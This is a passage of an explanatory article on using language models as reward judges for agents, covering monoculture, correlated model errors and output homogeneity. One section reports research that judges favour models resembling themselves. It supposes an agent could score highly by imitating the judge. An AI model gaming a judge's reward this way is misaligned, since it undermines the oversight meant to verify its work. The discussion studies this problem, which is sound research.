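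Rewarding a coded style can make training collapse. This happened when the researchers rewarded the squad for retreating from an opponent that also retreated. Both sides backed away and nobody fought, so the researchers had to stop using the retreat style against two of the opponents.

Some agents are language models that already have habits when training begins. *Instructing LLMs to Negotiate using Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) found that untrained models acting as buyers prioritized reaching a deal over getting a low price. They often gave in within a few turns or revealed their budget. The researchers' own 30-billion-parameter model opened with offers close to the most it could pay.

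They trained this buyer on a reward calculated from the final price, with no judge:

reward = (budget − price) / |budget − seller's cost|

If the budget is $50 and the seller's cost is $30, paying $35 earns a reward of 0.75 and paying $50 earns nothing. The buyer soon learned to open with much lower offers. For a while these were so low that many negotiations failed, but the buyer then learned to persuade sellers and eventually outperformed models more than ten times its size.

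An accurate reward can therefore train away a language model's tendency to settle. Liu and colleagues don't show what would happen if a judge with the same tendency assigned the reward. Their formula also wouldn't suit the user with the 60% rule, because it rewards any deal that is better than walking away.

### The missing experiment

None of these studies compared agents trained on a language model's reward with agents trained on the true reward, on both an ordinary goal and an unusual one that are equally hard for the agents. That comparison would best answer the question.

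One user might want a household robot to put mugs in the kitchen cupboard, while another wants them in the bathtub. In a simulation, the designer can make the cupboard and bathtub equally easy to reach and swap their positions between runs. If the agent observes only positions, the two tasks are identical for it, and only the descriptions given to the scorer make the bathtub unusual. The designer should first run the scorer without a goal to confirm that it scores the cupboard higher.

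The table shows two invented sets of results for the odd goal, with the percentage of mugs in the requested place.

| Reward | Ordinary goal | Odd goal, if the scorer is pulled | Odd goal, if the task is harder |
|---|---|---|---|
| True reward | 95% | 94% | 74% |
| Language model | 91% | 70% | 70% |
| Loss from using the language model | 4 points | 24 points | 4 points |

The agent trained on the language model's reward gets 70% on the odd goal whether the scorer is pulled toward typical behavior or the task is simply harder. Comparing against the true reward distinguishes the two cases. The extra loss for the odd goal is 20 points (24 − 4) if the scorer is pulled, and zero if the task is simply harder.

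The extra loss could still come from random mistakes if the scorer is less accurate on odd goals. To check this, the designer can train more agents on the true reward, with enough verdicts reversed at random to match the scorer's labeling accuracy. If those agents do well, the direction of the scorer's errors is the problem. The designer can also check where the robot leaves misplaced mugs. A scorer pulled toward typical behavior should produce a robot that leaves them in the cupboard, not in the sink or on the floor.

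The earlier studies suggest some precautions. The true reward has to come as often as the language model's, because agents in NetHack learned nothing from a rare one. The rewards for both goals should be the same size, and each goal should be worded in several ways.

The experiment also needs more training runs than these studies used. Suppose agent accuracy varies between runs with a standard deviation of 10 points. The extra loss combines four averages, so with n runs for each it has a standard error of 20/√n points. With three runs each, the standard error is 11.5 points, and the experiment would probably miss a real extra loss of 20 points. An 80% chance of detecting an extra loss of 10 points requires about 32 runs for each combination of goal and reward. Ideally, these runs would cover many pairs of goals, since mugs in bathtubs may not be representative of unusual goals in general.

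Goals with a number, such as the 60% rule, also let us check whether training adds to the scorer's pull. If the scorer switches from refusing to accepting at 52%, the trained agent should switch there too. If the agent switches at 48% instead, training has added to the pull.

Training and judging these agents would take little compute in a short game. Kwon and colleagues trained their Ultimatum Game agents for only 10,000 steps, and GPT-3 judged only 50 offers. The researchers saved those judgments and reused them as rewards.

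## Using the same judge as everyone else

If the woman with the 60% rule finds that her negotiator accepts 55%, she can switch to a competitor's, but this helps only if the new negotiator doesn't make the same mistake. Suppose five developers each use a judge that fails a given user 10% of the time. All five will fail her in one case in ten if they share the same judge, but in only one in 100,000 if they use separate judges that fail independently.

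Average accuracy is 90% either way, so no developer would notice the difference in its own tests. Sharing a judge lowers the chance that at least one of the five fails her from 41% to 10%. But when the shared judge fails her, all five fail her together, so she can't switch to one that works.

Separate scorers can also fail together, because some users are hard for all of them. Suppose one user in ten has an unusual goal, and each scorer fails 82% of those users and 2% of everyone else. The average failure rate is still 10%, but all five scorers now fail about 3.7% of users, or one in 27. Nearly all of these users have unusual goals. Many separate scorers pulled toward the same typical behavior can thus cause much of the same harm as a shared judge.

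### Counting the people whom every system fails

Researchers call it algorithmic monoculture when many decision-makers rely on the same algorithm, or on similar ones. In *Picking on the Same Person* (2022), Bommasani, Creel and colleagues proposed a measure of one possible result, outcome homogenization, in which the same people get bad outcomes everywhere:

homogenization = share of people whom every system fails / product of the systems' failure rates

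If failures were independent, the value would be 1. In the example with five scorers, it is 10,000 for a shared judge and about 3,700 for separate scorers that tend to fail the same users. For two systems that each fail 10% of users, the value can't exceed 10, so comparisons make sense only between groups of systems that are similar in number and accuracy.

Bommasani and colleagues used the measure to test whether sharing components makes systems fail the same people. They tested classifiers, not scorers or agents. In one experiment, they used US census records to predict whether people had jobs, how their income compared with the poverty line, and whether they had health insurance. They trained the three classifiers either on the same people or on separate samples from the same population. Across their datasets, sharing the training data generally increased homogenization but barely changed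 the error rates.

The census classifiers failed the same individuals more than they failed the same racial groups, for which the measure stayed near 1. An audit that compares only groups could therefore miss people whom every system fails. It could miss people with unusual goals in particular, because they may have little else in common.

Sharing a base model had mixed effects. On photos of celebrities, classifiers built on CLIP, an OpenAI model trained on images and text, failed together less often than classifiers trained from scratch. On text, the effect depended on how the base model was adapted. Classifiers that left the language model RoBERTa unchanged and trained only a final layer were the most homogeneous, but a method that left 99.92% of RoBERTa's parameters unchanged was about as homogeneous as one that retrained them all. So we can't tell how often two reward models will fail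 together from their shared base alone.

### How a better algorithm can make everyone worse off

A shared algorithm can also lower the overall quality of decisions, as Kleinberg and Raghavan showed in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (2021). In their main model, two firms each hire one person from the same pool, in random order. Each firm can use a private ranking of the candidates or a more accurate shared algorithm.

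Suppose three candidates are worth 10, 5 and 0 to either firm. In the Mallows model, a standard model of noisy rankings, each pair of candidates in the wrong order divides a ranking's probability by a fixed factor. Let that factor be 2 for the private rankings and 2.2 for the algorithm. The table shows the average value of the person a firm hires.

| The firm uses | Rival uses a private ranking | Rival uses the algorithm |
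|---|---|---|
| A private ranking | 6.21 | 6.14 |
| The algorithm | 6.41 | 6.19 |

Each firm hires better people with the algorithm, whatever its rival does. But when both firms use it, their hires average 6.19, compared with 6.21 under private rankings. The firm that hires second has to take the next candidate in the shared ranking. With a private ranking, it might have hired a good candidate whom the first firm had ranked too low.

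Kleinberg and Raghavan prove that this can happen whenever two conditions hold:

- When two independent, equally accurate rankings disagree about the best candidate, a ranking's top choice is better on average than its second choice.
- The firm that hires second does better if its rival used a less accurate ranking.

Both conditions always hold in the Mallows model, but not in every model of ranking. In the Plackett-Luce model, the second firm does exactly as well with the shared ranking's next choice as with a fresh ranking of equal accuracy. In a simulation with 15 candidates and a different kind of noise, the second firm did better with its rival's ranking than with an equally accurate one of its own.

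The losses in their examples are also modest. One is about 4%, and in another, with three firms, the average falls from 0.552 to 0.551. If the algorithm is much more accurate than the private rankings, both firms should use it.

The proof applies only loosely to developers who share a judge. A firm that hires someone removes that person from the pool, but a developer that trains an agent in a negotiating style doesn't stop others from using it. The closest parallel is competition for customers. Five developers could all build the negotiator that the judge scores highest and split the same customers, while nobody builds one that refuses 55%.

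### Does sharing exclude more people?

Hedden and Raghavan (2026), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, argue that critics have exaggerated the danger. If the number of jobs is fixed, the same number of people go without one whether or not firms share an algorithm. With three candidates, two jobs and random rankings, each candidate has a one-in-three chance of not getting a job either way. A single algorithm may also make discrimination easier to find and correct. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) concludes that monoculture doesn't seem to pose a grave risk to overall welfare in the hiring market it models.

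This defense is much weaker for agents, because serving one user well doesn't take a place away from another. Hedden and Raghavan concede that varied algorithms would give more people jobs if each firm hired everyone above a fixed score. They dismiss this case because it assumes that variety creates jobs. But software normally fits this case, since any number of users can have a negotiator that follows their instructions.

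They take more seriously the objection that a single algorithm loses the benefit of several independent opinions. They answer that the algorithms could be combined into one ensemble, which can do at least as well as the separate algorithms and often better, though they doubt that this is always practical.

An ensemble could still fail a user with an unusual goal. Suppose her rule is to refuse anything under 60%, and five judges given that rule start accepting at 52%, 54%, 56%, 58% and 60%. A majority vote would start accepting at 56%, which is closer to her rule than two of the judges but still too low. If five developers each used a different one of these judges, one of their agents could follow her rule exactly, and she could choose that agent.

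### Models often make the same mistakes

Using different judges helps less if they make the same errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured how often two models gave the same wrong answer when both got a multiple-choice question wrong.

| Set of questions | Models | Same wrong answer | If mistaken models chose at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helm | 71 | 60% | 33% |
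| HuggingFace | 349 | 42% | 13% |

More accurate models agreed more often on wrong answers, even when they came from different companies. In a statistical model that accounted for accuracy, sharing a developer added about 2 percentage points of agreement on Helm and 7 on HuggingFace, and sharing an architecture added about 8 on HuggingFace. Choosing judges from different companies should help somewhat, but most of the agreement would remain. Some pairs are also alike for no obvious reason. For example, when a Google model and one from the company Writer were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 99.87% of the time.

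Random choice is a low baseline, because some wrong answers are more tempting than others. Suppose a question has three wrong answers, which models pick 70%, 20% and 10% of the time when they err. Two models that err independently would then agree on 54% of the questions they both get wrong, not much less than the 60% on Helm. *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (2026) argues more generally that whether models agree "too much" depends on the baseline and on which models and questions researchers compare.

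The user gets the same wrong behavior everywhere, no matter why the judges agree. But the reason matters to a developer, because if an unusual goal is difficult for every judge, replacing one judge with another won't help much.

Kim and colleagues also had 20 language models rate résumés for job openings. They simulated up to 20 firms that each interviewed the top quarter of applicants for the same type of job. If 20 firms had chosen at random, about 0.3% of applicants would have gotten no interviews (0.75 to the 20th power). When each firm used a randomly chosen language model, about 20% got none. Some of those applicants were probably a poor fit for the job, so rejecting them was not a mistake.

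When each firm could hire only one person, applicants who got jobs ended up, on average, at firms they liked better if the firms shared a model, because the same people received several offers and could choose among them. Firms hired the best people when they used the latest model from each company. These models made more similar errors than a random selection of models, but their greater accuracy mattered more, so a developer shouldn't switch to a less accurate judge just to use a different one.

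### Judges favor models that resemble them

These shared mistakes also affect how models judge each other. If a judge and another model give the same wrong answer, the judge will mark that answer correct. Kim and colleagues found that judges overestimated the accuracy of models weaker than themselves, especially those from the same company. The judges underestimated stronger models because a judge can't give credit for a correct answer to a question it gets wrong itself.

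Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, measured this bias across nine judges and 39 other models. To compare two models, they used

similarity = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

If two models agree on 70% of questions and chance predicts 50%, their similarity is 0.4. The full measure also accounts for the probability each model gives to each answer.

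The judges then graded the models' written answers as correct or incorrect without an answer key. They gave higher scores to models more similar to themselves, with an average correlation of 0.84. This was partly because accurate models resemble accurate judges, but after the researchers controlled for accuracy, the correlation was still between 0.35 and 0.65, depending on the judge. For example, a large Qwen judge marked 71% of a small Qwen model's answers correct and 67% of a large Llama model's, though the Llama model was more accurate on multiple-choice versions of the questions (51% against 41%).

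The study shows a correlation, so we can't be sure that similarity raised the scores. It also used questions with correct answers rather than user goals. If the same bias affects rewards, though, an agent could earn high scores by behaving as the judge would, and developers who used that judge would all train their agents toward the same behavior.

Goel and colleagues also trained models on another model's labels, which is closer to how a language-model reward works. In 12 pairings, a larger "student" model learned from a smaller model's labels on 15 language tasks. Students gained more on tasks where they and the smaller model made different mistakes. The trained students also correctly answered 71.9% of the questions that the smaller model got wrong but that they could have learned to answer from correct labels. An agent might therefore recover from some of a judge's scattered mistakes,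 though probably not from a consistent pull toward typical behavior.

In a separate comparison of 130 models, Goel and colleagues found that more capable models from different developers made more similar mistakes. The models all date from early 2025 or before, so the finding may not hold for current ones.

### How alike models' writing is

The best-known evidence that models are alike comes from their writing. For *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang and colleagues collected 50 responses from each of 25 models to each of 100 open-ended requests, besides the human ratings discussed earlier. The average cosine similarity between different models' responses to the same request ranged from 71% to 82%, while responses to unrelated requests scored 10% to 20%.

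Some responses matched word for word. Two Qwen models both wrote the motto "Empower Your Journey: Unlock Success, Build Wealth, Transform Yourself." When asked for a metaphor about time, the 25 models seemed to produce just two clusters of responses, one comparing time to a river and the other to a weaver.

Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) reexamined these claims in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, using responses from 15 newer models and original responses that Jiang and colleagues had shared from 43 models. The two-cluster claim failed on both sets. The table shows the percentage of responses that used each metaphor. Some responses used more than one.

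| Metaphor | 15 newer models | 43 original models |
|---|---|---|
| River | 80.5 | 90.2 |
| Weaver or weaving | 13.6 | 3.3 |

There was one dominant metaphor and many rare ones. Time was also among the least varied of the 12 topics that Schaeffer and colleagues tested, so the example favored the original claim.

They also questioned the comparison with unrelated requests, because any two sensible answers to the same request share a topic and some vocabulary. They therefore measured the similarity of response pairs that answered the same request with different ideas, such as time as a river and time as a thief. Between 20% and 32% of these pairs scored above 0.8, the threshold Jiang and colleagues had used as a sign of convergence.

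People have compared time to a river since ancient Greece, so without a human baseline, we can't tell whether models repeat themselves more than people would. Schaeffer and colleagues tried to collect human answers but didn't use them because they suspected that language models had written most of them.

Jiang and colleagues concluded that preserving variety would require changes to training. Schaeffer and colleagues showed that rewording the request also helps. When they asked models to write as a poet who avoids clichés, or to avoid the metaphor that most models would choose, the most common idea's share of classifiable responses fell from 48% to about 35%. But the number of different ideas didn't clearly rise, and they didn't test whether the responses were as good.

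Part of the original finding still holds. In *Artificial Hivemind*, 61.2% of response pairs had a similarity above 0.8, even with a sampling method meant to increase variety. That is 1.9 to 3.1 times the rate for pairs with different ideas. The cause of the similarity is unclear. Jiang and colleagues suggest that developers may share sources of training data or train on text generated by other models, and they call for research into this.

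People and models have been compared on a different task. In *We're Different, We're the Same* (2025), Wenger and Kenett gave creativity tests to both, and the models' answers were much more alike than the people's. According to *Ordinary, Reasonable Chatbots* (2026), this remained true after they controlled for how the answers were structured.

*Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026) compared models from 2024 to 2026 on 25 measures. It found that newer models differed more from each other in wording and detailed content, although they were more similar in overall meaning. Individual models had also become more repetitive.

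All of this evidence is about how models write, so it doesn't show that they score behavior alike. Two models could both compare time to a river and still disagree about whether a negotiator should accept 55%.

### The missing test with agents

No published study seems to have tested agents that different developers trained with a shared judge. Researchers could do this by training starting agents from five developers for the same users in three ways: with one shared judge, with a different judge for each developer, and with the true reward. The judges should be about equally accurate on unusual goals, and each should be used in turn as the shared judge, so that the result doesn't depend on a single good or bad one.

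The main result would be the share of users whom all five agents fail. Suppose this is 24% with a shared judge, 8% with different judges and 1% with the true reward. Sharing the judge would then account for 16 percentage points. Another 7 points would come from using language models as judges instead of the true reward, and the remaining 1 point from difficult tasks or weaknesses the agents have in common.

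### What a developer can do

Developers can start by choosing judges whose failures overlap as little as possible. Suppose a developer offers two agents, each trained with a different judge, and lets users pick the one that suits them. Judges A and B each fail 10% of users with unusual goals, and 8% of these users fail with both. Judge C fails 14%, but only 3% fail with both A and C. Pairing A with C therefore leaves fewer users without a suitable agent than pairing A with B, even though C fails more users than B does.

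To find such pairs of judges, the developer can give both judges the conflicting pairs from the earlier test and count the failures they share. If each judge gets 30 of 200 pairs wrong, independent errors would coincide on about 4.5 pairs (0.15 × 0.15 × 200). If they coincide on 18, the homogenization measure is 4 (18 / 4.5), and the second judge adds much less protection than an independent one would. A test of this size can practically compare only two judges at a time. With five independent judges that each failed 10% of the time, the developer would need about 100,000 pairs to expect one failure by all five.

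A developer also needs to know which judges its competitors' agents fail with, and its own tests can't show that. Kim and colleagues suggest that public leaderboards track correlations between models, and Goel and colleagues ask researchers to publish results for each question as well as overall scores. A public set of unusual goals, with each judge's verdicts, would let developers look for shared failures without revealing anything about their own users. *Monoculture Robust Learning* (2026) aims more directly to control the joint error of individually accurate predictors.

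Judges don't need to disagree about everything. *Task-Dependent Evaluation of LLM Output Homogenization* (2025) points out that some sameness is desirable, depending on the task. For example, every negotiator should calculate the user's share correctly, and a developer gains nothing from a judge that differs from others by getting the arithmetic wrong.

The most important thing is to keep conditioning the judge on each user. *Linguistic Monoculture in LLM-Assisted Language Use* (2026) used a mathematical model of people writing with AI and found that shared models can reduce variety to low levels, while personalization can preserve it. The same logic applies to a shared judge. If its pull weight is 0, the 60% user and the 20% user get different agents that follow their rules, even if every developer uses that judge. If its pull weight is 0.4, as in the earlier example, every developer's agents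 will use 52% and 28% instead.

Developers should also check who writes the rubrics. Five different judges could all still fail the 60% user if one language model turned her request into the vague rubric that rewards "a good deal" and gave it to all of them. She should approve the rubric, and code should check her threshold, so that neither the rubric nor the threshold check depends on which judge the developer chose.
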